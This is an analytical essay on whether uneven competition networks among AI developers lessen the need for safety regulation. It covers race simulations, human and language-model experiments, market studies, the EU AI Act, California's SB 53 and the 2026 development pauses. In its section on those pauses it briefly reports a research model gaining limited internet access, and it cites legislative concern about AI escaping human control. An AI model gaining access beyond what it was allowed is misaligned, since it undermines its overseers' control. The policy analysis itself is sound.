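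The model came closest to the data when copying was so weak that an agent 60 units behind another would copy it only 65% of the time. In the network simulations, an agent that far behind copies the leader almost every time. The experiment therefore offers no support for the near-certain copying that the hub effect depends on. It doesn't measure how much people copy, though, because players saw only their own rival and raced only once.

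Adding conditional strategies to a network could change the effect of hubs, depending on how developers respond to several rivals at once. In Han and colleagues' version of the race for larger groups, a conditionally safe developer plays safe only if everyone in its group did so in the previous round. Suppose each rival independently plays safe 90% of the time. A developer with four rivals would see all of them play safe in 66% of rounds, but a hub with 40 rivals would see this in only 1.5%. The hub would nearly always play unsafe, so uneven connections would make the race more dangerous. If developers respond instead to the share of rivals who play unsafe, as the students in Aragón did, the number of links may hardly matter. A two-player experiment can't distinguish between these rules, because they are the same when there is only one rival.

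The experiment also left out harm to others. An unsafe company risked only its own earnings, while a real disaster could hurt rivals and the public. That risk to others might make people more careful, or it might make them less careful because they would bear only part of the harm themselves.

### The experiment that is still missing

None of the experiments covered here had people play the race on networks of different shapes, which would be the most direct test of the claim about AI. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the project behind the race experiment, plans to study penalties for unsafe development, rewards for safe development and safety agreements, but its description does not mention networks.

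Such an experiment would need a lattice and a network with large hubs, each with several separate groups and the same average number of rivals per player. A maximum risk of 60% would be a good choice because the simulations give a clear prediction there. If every pair of rivals has its own prize, a hub that always plays safe and has ten rivals, eight of them also safe, earns about 483 units on average, while an unsafe player whose only rival is that hub earns about 49. An agent that compares total earnings would copy the hub, so safe play should spread further on the network with hubs.

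Some groups should see their rivals' total earnings, and others should see their rivals' earnings per rival. If hubs raised safety only when people could see totals, that would be strong evidence for the mechanism in the simulations. It would also matter whether players had to treat all their rivals alike, and whether everyone in a neighbourhood competed for the same prize or each pair competed for its own, as in the model by Cimpeanu and colleagues.

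This would be expensive, because even a network of 600 people contains few hubs, as the Aragón experiment showed. Language models are cheap by comparison, and several research groups have tested whether they could stand in for people.

### Language models in the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, gave the same two-player race to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They also repeated the regression on the public data from the human experiment and obtained almost identical coefficients.

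In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close at 54%, but the other models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were at 22% and 33%. The models also responded differently to risk. For five of them, the researchers give separate rates of unsafe play over the whole race at each risk level, based on 20 simulated players per level. The rates for people leave out the first round.

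| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted even more sharply to risk, playing unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest.

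GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same averages as people but played differently. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each group of players to predict the next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight in the predictions for people, but only 7% in those for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%, although it played unsafe far less often than they did. The figure for people warrants some caution because the statistical model predicted their moves only slightly better than chance.

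People also differed much more from one another than copies of a model did. The researchers sorted the human players into four types by how they played. The two largest types were aggressive starters (50% of people) and cautious starters (39%). Among the GPT-5-nano players, 99% were cautious starters, while almost none of the players from the three Gemini models were. A population of copies of one model therefore lacks the mix of steady cooperators, steady defectors and responsive players seen in the human experiments.

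It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17%. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same game with a different story or replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with letters. The seven models may have understood the race better, but this test can't confirm that.

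Changing the instruction about risk from the most cautious to the boldest raised models' unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A researcher could therefore get nearly any level of safety from a simulated race by changing one sentence in the prompt. Among people, measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to unsafe play.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. The theory says that more rivals should make unsafe development more common, but neither model showed a steady rise:

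| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe much more often in these races than in two-player races, but the researchers did not run a matching two-player version, so the extra rivals may not be the reason. The payoffs also changed. When every company plays safe, each earns 0.33 per round in a three-company race but loses 0.2 in a five-company race, because more companies share the same market while each still pays the full cost of safety. Everyone in these races also competed with everyone else, so the results don't show how hubs affect play.

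### Language models on the human networks

The Aragón experiment is a better check for networks, because people played on the same networks with the same payoffs. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose their model, a version of Meta's Llama 4, from nine open models because its average cooperation level on the lattice was closest to the students', so some of the similarity in averages comes from that choice. The nine models cooperated at widely different levels, and even altered versions of the same Llama model differed.

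The chosen model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the levelling off that followed, but it was much less accurate about individuals. On the fixed lattice, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points among students and 6.9 among the agents. With shuffled neighbours, it was 20.9 among students on both networks, and 4.7 and 8.9 among agents. The spread was similar only on the fixed heterogeneous network (15.8 among students and 14.8 among agents).

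The agents' reactions to their neighbours differed more from the students'. After cooperating, agents and students differed in their chance of cooperating again by an average of 39 percentage points on the fixed lattice and 32 on the heterogeneous network. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced these differences to 25 and 21 points, but did not make the agents respond as students do.

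These errors matter for the missing race experiment. If agents reach a human-like average by reacting differently from people, we have no reason to expect the average to stay human-like when the payoffs or the shape of the network change. This already happened in the shuffled rounds, where results on the two networks differed far more among agents than among students.

Qiu compared network shapes with a different model and also found no benefit from hubs. Over 20 rounds, both agents cooperated on 47.8% of links in a regular network, where everyone had four neighbours, and on 42.0% in a scale-free network. Qiu measured less clustering in the regular network than in the other three tested, so something other than the tight clusters Qiu suggests must explain its higher cooperation. Removing information about how an agent's neighbours had behaved as a group from the prompt reduced cooperation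 from about 45% to 25%. Removing the record of an agent's own dealings with each partner had little effect. This is hard to reconcile with direct reciprocity, which may explain why fixed neighbours help people cooperate.

An older study shows how much the answer depends on the model. Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, repeated the ring experiments of Rand and colleagues with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as they were in 2024. With two neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6, people had cooperated more on a fixed ring than with changing partners, whereas GPT-4 cooperated more with changing partners. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the number of neighbours or the benefit, and tended to switch between cooperating and defecting from one round to the next.

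GPT-4 cooperated more on fixed rings when b/c was high and neighbours were few, much as people do. The comparison with changing partners showed that lasting neighbours were not the cause. Without that comparison, a researcher might have concluded that GPT-4 had reproduced the human result. Language models may still be useful for finding confusing instructions or choosing payoffs before a large experiment, but testing whether hubs make an AI race safer among people requires human participants.

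## Do results about students and simulated agents apply to AI companies and states?

To apply either body of work to AI, we first have to decide what in the industry corresponds to each part of the model.

| Part of the model | Closest match in AI | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Member | A company that trains its own large models, or a state that backs such companies | A company is a group of people with different aims |
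| Link | Two developers want the same customers or the same breakthrough, and can copy each other | Developers also copy companies they don't compete with |
| Payoff | Revenue, investment or market value | These depend on much besides safety |
| Copying | Adopting a successful rival's approach to safety | Outsiders see a rival's products more easily than its precautions |

The timing doesn't match well either. Simulated developers copy each other after a race is over, and the simulations on scale-free networks ran for 10,000 generations. If the real prize is a lasting lead, companies will race for it only once. We could instead treat each new model as a separate race, which gives a few races a year, but then no single prize is likely to outweigh everything else, as the prize does in the short race.

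### Companies may not copy their own rivals

The hub effect depends on rivals copying each other. In the earlier example of a hub with ten rivals, eight of them safe, an unsafe hub at first earns more than a safe one (6.75 against 4). It falls behind only because the safe rivals it beats copy it and become unsafe too. If companies in other markets copied it instead, its eight safe rivals would stay safe and it would keep earning 6.75. Unsafe hubs would then earn more than safe ones, and the companies copying them would become unsafe.

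The b/c > k rule for homogeneous networks also becomes stricter in this case. Suppose each member plays with h others and can copy g others, and l members are in both groups. Under the same assumptions as before, the condition becomes b/c > hg/l. If each member plays with four others and can copy four, b/c must exceed 4 when the two groups are identical, but 8 when they share only two members.

### The frontier has few developers, and most of them compete

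The simulated scale-free networks had 1,000 developers with four rivals each on average, so only 0.4% of all possible pairs raced each other. By contrast, frontier AI in late 2026 has few developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and perhaps a dozen developers are close enough to count as rivals if we include Meta and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most of them offer similar products, mainly chatbots, coding tools and model access for other businesses. American and Chinese developers don't compete in some markets for political reasons, but within each country nearly all of them compete with each other.

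If all twelve compete with one another, each has 11 rivals, so none is a hub. Some of these companies are much larger than others, but in the 2022 model a developer's influence comes only from its number of rivals. The well-mixed version of the model therefore fits the frontier better than the scale-free one.

In such a small population, copying is even worse for safety than the earlier limits suggest, because those limits assume a large population. Suppose six of the twelve are safe. Each safe developer has only five safe rivals, because it can't race itself, while each unsafe developer has six safe rivals to beat. With N developers and a separate prize for each pair, safety is favoured in the short race, in the same sense as before, only if

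(1 − p_r)s < (N − 2) / (3N − 2).

With s = 1.5, the condition gives these limits:

| Developers who all race and copy each other | Safety is favoured if p_r is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | No value below 1 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.80 |
| Very many | 0.78 |

The first row may be the relevant one for states. If the race is between the United States and China, there is one link and no wider network. When one side is safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe side earns more on average, so copying the more successful side always leads away from safety.

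The same happens with any number of developers if they all compete for one prize. A safe developer loses to any unsafe one in the same race, so the unsafe ones always earn more. Han and colleagues found a limit of 0.94 for five developers, but their groups of five came from a larger population. Developers in that population could also copy the winners of safe races elsewhere, whereas a developer at the frontier has no such races to learn from.

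These calculations compare average earnings. If an unsafe winner had just suffered a disaster, its rivals would probably not copy it.

### The wider industry is uneven in a different way

Cimpeanu and colleagues cite collaboration studies by Schilling and Phelps (2007) and Newman (2004) as evidence of uneven networks, but these studies are much older than today's AI industry.

The network of companies around the frontier developers is almost certainly uneven. Nvidia sells chips to most of them, a few cloud companies rent out much of the computing power, and thousands of companies build applications on a handful of models. But most links are contracts between suppliers, investors and customers. Nvidia doesn't race the developers who buy its chips, and a company that makes an application can't learn how to train a model safely by copying a chip designer. Some links combine several roles, as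 when Google invests in Anthropic, rents computing power to it and competes with it.

A company at the centre of this web can influence others by setting terms. For example, a cloud company could require its customers to test their AI systems before release. Such terms may influence companies more than imitation does, but the model doesn't include them.

The scale-free model fits application companies better. A large software company may compete in dozens of markets and a start-up in only one, so companies differ in how many rivals they have, and each market offers a separate prize. Even there, entry costs could remove the hubs' advantage. This competition also affects the safety of particular products, which matters less for the argument about a race to build the most capable systems.

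### Companies probably copy success more than students do

Companies arguably resemble the simulated agents more than the students in Aragón do. Companies follow their rivals' results closely. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google, Anthropic and Meta released their own chatbots within about a year. Companies can also see a rival's total revenue more easily than its revenue per market, whereas the students never saw totals.

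Companies also have a better reason to copy than the students, who had the payoff table. A company often can't tell why a rival is doing well, so copying may be a sensible shortcut.

Experiments on small markets show how people behave when they don't know the payoffs. Economists often use a Cournot market, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Producing little is the cooperative choice for the firms because it keeps the price high, although customers would prefer more output.

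In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005) had 162 people play a market of this kind for 60 rounds. Each round, the program formed new groups of three, and each player chose one of five actions, which stood for output levels from 20 to 40 units. The players knew that their earnings depended on the three choices in their group, but not how.

Copying a direct rival is harmful in this market. In the Nash equilibrium, all three firms produce 30 units and earn 900 points each, and none can earn more by changing its output alone. If one firm raises its output to 40, its earnings drop to 800, but the other two firms' earnings drop to 600, so it becomes the highest earner. If the others copy it, all three earn nothing.

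A firm that watches similar firms in other markets learns the opposite lesson. It sees them earning 900 with an output of 30 while it earns 800 with 40, so it has a reason to go back. The researchers tested this by varying what players could see:

| What players saw after each round | Average profit in rounds 31 to 60 |
|---|---|
| Players with the same role in other groups | 805 |
| Both kinds of player | 691 |
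| Their direct rivals | 605 |

The theory predicts this order, but with larger differences. In the long run, pure copying would lead to profits of 900 in the first case and zero in the last.

The players also responded to earnings. When they could see their direct rivals, a lead of 100 points for the highest earner raised the chance that a player would change action by about 5 percentage points. When they could see only players in other groups, the increase was about 1 percentage point. About a tenth of the players copied the highest earner or kept their own action in more than 80% of rounds. These results are much clearer evidence of copying than the network experiments produced, probably because these players didn't know the payoffs.

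So the more companies resemble simulated agents, the less reassuring the comparison is. Copying can help cooperation on a large network with hubs, but in a small market where everyone faces the same rivals, it rewards whoever harms the others most. An unsafe developer gains in the same way, by taking the prize from its safe rivals, even when every developer would earn more if all were safe.

### Small markets can learn restraint

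Players may copy their rivals only at first. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) also let players see every firm's output and profit without telling them how the two were related. The markets became highly competitive within 50 periods. After about 100 periods, players had begun to produce less, and output eventually fell far below the Nash level. The researchers' models of individual choices suggest that players stopped copying the most profitable rival.

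Those markets had two or three firms. In a comment with the same title, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) compared markets of two and four firms over 1,200 periods of four seconds each. Three of the six two-firm markets sustained the output that maximized the firms' joint profit, and the other three settled near the Nash level. None of the six four-firm markets became permanently collusive. In the last 50 periods, their average profit per firm was 258, compared with 392 at the Nash level and 613 under full cooperation.

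The exact rates are uncertain because there were six markets of each size, but the difference fits earlier work. Huck, Normann and Oechssler reviewed many shorter experiments in 2004 and concluded that four firms are usually enough to prevent collusion without an explicit agreement.

If AI developers learn to hold back for safety the way players learned to limit output, two or three leading developers might manage it, but a dozen probably wouldn't. Even two or three might not have time, since in the two-firm markets it took about 400 periods for typical output to stay below the Nash level. A bad period cost those players a few cents. AI developers will get far fewer chances to learn, and one mistake could be very harmful.

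The 2005 and 2015 experiments both recruited players through universities, so it would help to know how managers behave. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* mentions one experiment by Waichman and colleagues that included managers. When players couldn't communicate, collusion was more common with two firms than with three, but the difference was not significant among the managers. The number of firms may therefore have less effect on collusion among people who run companies.

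### Companies and governments decide as groups

In most of the network experiments, each player decided alone. Boards and committees make many of the important decisions in companies and governments, and groups tend to play differently than individuals do.

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in situations that mix shared and conflicting interests. Groups were generally more competitive with each other than individuals were. The gap was larger when group members made one joint decision and when the conflict of interest was severe, and both conditions apply to companies in the short race. The gap was smaller when the researchers had the opponent respond in kind, which suggests that groups cooperate more when they expect retaliation.

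Charness and Sutter (2012) conclude in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, from a wider range of experiments, that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, this means defecting. When players expect to meet again, it can mean cooperating, because defecting now may lead the other player to defect later. In an experiment by Cooper and Kagel (2023), two-person teams played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed end. They learned to cooperate faster than individuals, and their cooperation was more stable. The increase in cooperation came mainly from teams that cooperated first in the hope that the other team would follow.

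Which result applies to AI depends on how long the race lasts. Companies that expect to compete over many product releases have a reason to cooperate early and see whether their rivals do the same. In a short race this reason mostly disappears, because retaliation comes too late.

Neither result supports the hub effect. If companies are better than students at working out their own interests, they should depend less on copying. Networks could therefore matter less among players who are more calculating, as they did in Cimini and Sánchez's simulations of best response.

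### Contracts, law, reputation and harm to outsiders

The simulations and network experiments leave out much of what shapes the behaviour of real companies. Their players can't sign contracts that a court would enforce or sue each other, and in most cases they can't talk. *Cooperation through communication* (Kagel, 2018) shows how much talking can matter. When opponents in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds could talk freely, 95% to 100% cooperated in the first round, whether they played alone or in teams of two. They talked mostly about how much more they would earn by cooperating and hardly mentioned punishment.

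AI companies can talk to each other too, although competition law limits what rivals may agree on. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* gives examples of cooperation that existing race models leave out, such as shared safety tests and joint attempts to find weaknesses in each other's AI systems. States can sign treaties, but no court can reliably force a major power to keep one.

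The race model represents reputation only as the chance of being caught and losing a round of sales. A real scandal could drive customers away for years. It could also hurt careful rivals if the public stopped trusting AI in general, which would weaken each company's reason to protect its own reputation. The review treats the effect of scandals on developers as an open question.

The most important omission for regulation is harm to people outside the race. The review partly defends leaving it out, on the grounds that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. But a cyberattack or a biological weapon made with AI's help could mainly hurt people who had no part in the race.

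A simple extension shows how far such harm would widen the safety dilemma. Suppose that two unsafe developers race each other, and that with probability p_r the race ends in a disaster that costs the public h times the value of the prize. Counting this harm along with the developers' average earnings per round, safety is the better outcome if

p_r > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + h).

With s = 1.5, the limit is 0.33 when the public suffers no harm, 0.17 when the harm equals the prize and 0.03 when it is ten times the prize. The calculation leaves out any public benefit from faster development, which would raise the limit. The upper limit of the safety dilemma stays at 0.78 in a large well-mixed population, because harm to the public doesn't change what developers earn or whom they copy. With harm of ten times the prize, copying would therefore lead to the wrong outcome at nearly every p_r from 0.03 to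 0.78.

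## Which governance arguments survive?

Work on AI races has led to four arguments about regulation, which depend on network effects to different degrees.

| Argument | Does it need a network effect? |
|---|---|
| Uneven connections lessen the need for regulation | Yes |
| Policy should make connections more uneven | Yes |
| Rules for a few leading developers can change the whole field | Only if other developers are supposed to copy the leaders |
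| Races create a safety dilemma that may need intervention | No |

### Uneven connections lessen the need for regulation

This is the main conclusion of the 2022 race model, and it holds only under several conditions. Developers must differ widely in how many rivals they have, and they must copy rivals whose total earnings are higher. Each pair of rivals must compete for its own prize, at little extra cost per rival. The probability of a disaster, p_r, must be in the upper part of the safety dilemma, because hubs didn't help in the lower part. Harm to people outside the race must also be small enough to ignore.

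Experiments with people are mainly relevant to the premise about copying. The Aragón results leave that premise without good support, but they don't refute it for companies, which probably follow each other's success more closely than the participants did.

The other premises are doubtful for reasons unrelated to the experiments. Nearly all frontier AI developers compete with each other, so none of them is a hub. Even if a new experiment found a strong hub effect among people, the argument would still not hold for frontier AI. It would become more plausible for markets with many companies, such as the market for AI applications.

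Regulators also need to know how likely a disaster is, but the simulations measure only how common unsafe development is. Suppose uneven connections halved the number of unsafe developers from 900 to 450, and each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster that affected everyone. The chance of at least one disaster would fall only from 99.99% to 98.9%. With ten unsafe developers, halving the number would cut the chance from 9.6% to 4.9%. The hub effect needs many developers, and with that many it may do little to prevent a disaster that any one of them could cause.

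Neither of the two laws discussed below uses this argument. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, which two of the modellers co-wrote, doesn't mention networks in its section on regulation either.

### Policy should make connections more uneven

This argument depends on everything the first one does, and also on a government being able to change who competes with whom without causing worse problems. If twelve developers all compete with each other, there are 66 pairs of rivals. A government would have to stop 55 of those pairs from competing to create a network in which one developer is the hub and the other eleven compete only with it. Competition law normally forbids dividing up markets in this way.

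If safety then improved, reduced competition alone could explain it, without any effect from hubs. In the race model, the dilemma is milder when fewer rivals compete for the same prize.

Uneven connections can also make later intervention more expensive. In *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023) simulated an outside institution that pays agents to cooperate in a weak Prisoner's Dilemma. They used the same two kinds of scale-free network as the race model, with 2,000 or 5,000 agents. The institution could pay cooperators when cooperation was low in the whole population, or pay only those with few cooperating neighbours or those with many links.

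On Barabási–Albert networks, small payments to many cooperators could leave cooperation lower than no payments would. The payments sustained cooperators in areas where defectors exploited them, and defection then spread from there to larger groups of cooperators. Successful schemes had to make very large payments, often many times those needed on a lattice, or pay nearly every cooperator, partly because cooperation was already high on these networks, which left less to gain.

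When agents copied a random neighbour with some chance of error, the cheapest effective schemes cost at most a tenth as much on networks with many triangles as on those with few. A government that wanted uneven connections would therefore need to know whether the network it was creating had many triangles. Cimpeanu and colleagues advise institutions to study both the network and its members' behaviour before paying anyone.

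These simulations show that uneven connections aren't an easy substitute for intervention, even among simulated agents. They cover rewards in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though, so they don't show what a legal requirement would do in an AI race.

A few developers with many connections may also gain too much power. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, say it is critical to prevent power from concentrating in fewer large technology companies. They suggest studying ways to share AI profits more widely. Sharing profits widely is hard to combine with a policy of giving a few companies a more central position.

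### Rules for a few leading developers can change the whole field

The argument for regulating the leading AI developers has two versions. In one, other developers copy the leaders, so a rule for a few developers changes the behavior of many. In the other, the leaders cause most of the risk, so a rule for them works even if nobody copies them.

Suppose the regulated developers account for a share r of the total risk, and a share m of the remaining risk comes from developers who follow their example. If complying removes a developer's risk entirely, the rule removes r of the total risk directly and m(1 − r) through imitation, for a total of r + m(1 − r).

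| Situation | Risk from regulated developers | Others who follow | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many equally dangerous developers | 1% | None | 1% |
| Many equally dangerous developers | 1% | Half | 50.5% |
| A few developers hold most of the danger | 90% | None | 90% |
| A few developers hold most of the danger | 90% | Half | 95% |

The first two rows resemble the 2022 model, where hubs were about 1% of developers. When hubs are that rare, almost all the benefit has to come from copying. Experiments with people give only limited support for such copying, because planted cooperators had a modest effect on their direct neighbours and none on people further away.

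The 2023 simulations also weaken the case for relying on hubs. When agents always copied their highest-earning neighbour, paying only well-connected cooperators avoided the fall in cooperation that careless payments could cause, but influencing hubs took very large payments. Schemes that ignored poorly connected agents often wasted money. A law can compel hubs to comply without large payments, but poorly connected developers would still need to follow the hubs' example.

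If the danger is concentrated in a few developers, none of this matters much. But the danger may move to other developers. In the short race a safe developer loses to an unsafe one, so a rule that slows the current leaders could let an unregulated rival overtake them and become the main source of risk. A rule aimed at the few dangerous developers therefore also has to cover whoever reaches the frontier next, including developers in other countries.

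### Why two existing laws single out leading developers

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission with amendments up to July 2026, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

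The law's recitals explain the reasons for its rules. According to *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. It applies to models rather than companies, so a small company with a sufficiently capable model would also fall under it.

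*Recital 110* treats systemic risk as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capability, and the Commission can take the number of users into account. Reach connects a model to its users, not to rival developers. A widely used model can harm more people when it fails, whether or not anyone copies its developer.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

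The legislature again justified the first level by capability, warning in its findings that advanced systems could enable hacking or biological attacks, or escape human control. Legislators set the revenue threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The threshold was also a political compromise. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists its increase from $100 million to $500 million among changes made to address opposition.

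The legislators evidently didn't expect good practice to spread reliably by imitation. They noted that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily but that some developers' reporting was inadequate, so they made reporting compulsory. They also thought smaller companies might later become dangerous and need further legislation.

Both laws therefore rely on concentration, so the weak results of network experiments don't count against them. This doesn't settle whether their thresholds and duties are well chosen.

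### Races create a safety dilemma

The fourth argument doesn't depend on a network. It assumes that skipping precautions saves time, that winning is worth a lot, that developers can't make binding agreements, and that the risk falls within the range where the safety dilemma arises.

Many people besides the researchers behind the race model have made similar arguments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites a 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. It also cites Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who considered how competition and talk of a race could undermine cooperation on responsible development. But it cites economic research too, in which competition encourages innovation under some conditions and discourages it under others, so rivalry alone does not prove that there is a dangerous race.

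The evidence from people broadly fits this argument. On most fixed networks, cooperation declined when players had no way to make agreements or choose their partners, so people can't be relied on to solve such dilemmas unaided. Unsafe play was also common in the race game, although that experiment can't show that competition was the cause.

A dilemma does not automatically justify strict regulation either. Opponents who could talk freely cooperated readily in the laboratory, so a forum where developers can agree on precautions might sometimes be enough. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest using transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to ease the pressure to match an unsafe rival. They also recommend experiments on legal liability and coordinated slowdowns.

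### The pauses of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, two leading developers slowed down. "Managing frontier AI risk", which OpenAI published that November, reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no specific incident prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

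Not all rivals slowed down after OpenAI's pause. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These releases are weak evidence of how Google reacted, because developers train models well before they release them. After Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to the page title of *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A developer can support rules without delaying a model, and a few days were too short to show whether anyone would delay one.

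These events don't test the idea that developers copy a safe leader. OpenAI was responding to an incident. Anthropic's delay came later, but the company gave its own reasons, and nothing suggests it copied a rival because of that rival's earnings. A six-week delay is also different from a strategy of always playing safe.

Amodei's reasoning is closer to the fourth argument. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He opposes a general halt, partly to prevent authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, but he calls for mandatory testing and for blocking the training or release of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities.

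A developer caught in a safety dilemma would want rules like these, because they bind its rivals too. But a leading company might also want them if it expected smaller rivals to struggle with the cost, so a developer's request for such rules is only weak evidence that the dilemma exists.

### Higher cooperation can cost too much

Even in a real dilemma, the policy that makes the most developers safe isn't necessarily the best one. Han and colleagues (2024) simulated a well-mixed population of 50 agents playing a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. An outside institution could reward cooperators or punish defectors. The researchers measured welfare as the agents' total payoff minus the institution's spending.

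In one case, only 0.7 of every unit the institution spent reached a cooperator. Welfare was highest with a reward of about 1.2, when only about half the agents cooperated. The institution spends 1.71 to deliver a reward of that size, so 0.51 is lost for each cooperator, who adds just 1 to the group's total payoff. With a reward of 2, the loss would be 0.86, leaving only 0.14 of that gain.

Punishment had a similar limit. When each unit the institution spent took 3 units from defectors, welfare was highest with about 80% cooperation. In another version, where agents rewarded or punished each other directly, punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward but lower welfare.

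The researchers suggest that the same point applies to safe technology development, although they didn't model an AI race. The race model leaves out both the cost of enforcement, which weakens the case for regulation, and harm to the public, which strengthens it. A policymaker would have to estimate both, and the share of developers who play safe can't replace either estimate.

### Possibilities are not forecasts

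The modellers could fairly reply that they never meant their simulations to predict what AI companies will do. An idealised model shows what can follow from stated assumptions, which is useful when data on the real race are scarce. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* similarly defends simple models of people and AI agents as "highly stylized" but useful for building intuition. It also calls existing models of AI development incomplete and recommends combining computational models with experiments and data.

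On this view, the 2022 result is still valuable because it shows that an analysis that assumes everyone races everyone can overstate the need for regulation. Anyone who bases a rule on such an analysis should check whether the conclusion changes on other networks.

But in similar models, uneven connections made harmful unsafe development more common in part of the long race, and a hub that plays safe only when all its rivals do would nearly always play unsafe. Because these models produce both favourable and unfavourable outcomes, a policymaker can't tell from them which to expect. The claim that uneven connections lessen the need for regulation goes further than the reply allows, because it assumes that real developers resemble the favourable case.

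The fourth argument also comes from idealised models, and the same standard applies to it. These models show that a dilemma can arise, which is a reason to look for one and prepare for it, but they can't show that a particular race has one or that a particular rule would do more good than harm.

### What would justify regulating less?

How much evidence a policymaker needs depends on how valuable a rule would be without any network effect. Suppose a rule's expected benefit is v times its cost if uneven connections make no difference. Let q be the probability that they do help, and e the share of the rule's benefit that they would then make unnecessary. The expected benefit falls to v(1 − qe) times the cost, so dropping the rule makes sense only if

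qe > 1 − 1/v.

If the effect would make 60% of the rule's benefit unnecessary, a policymaker needs the following confidence that it is real:

| Benefit of the rule divided by its cost | Confidence needed to drop it |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | More than 15% |
| 1.5 | More than 56% |
| 2 | More than 83% |
| 10 | No confidence is enough |

Weak evidence could therefore justify dropping a rule that was barely worthwhile, but not one that prevents far more harm than it causes. The standard for dropping a rule should be somewhat higher than the calculation implies, because the calculation is based on both mistakes being equally easy to correct. A government can repeal an unnecessary rule, but the harm from a disaster may be permanent.

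Researchers would need to map which developers compete and which ones they copy to reach high confidence, without using research partnerships as a stand-in. They would also need records of when each developer adopted a safety practice and whose example it followed. SB 53 may help with these records, because it requires large developers to publish and explain any material change to their safety plans within 30 days. Changes that tended to follow those of better-connected rivals would be some evidence of influence, although developers might also be reacting to the same incident or law.

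Experiments could then test whether teams of managers follow a successful hub when its total earnings are visible. Any estimate used for policy would also have to include harm to the public. If the results were favourable, regulators could sensibly try lighter rules first in a market with many AI application companies and limited potential for harm.
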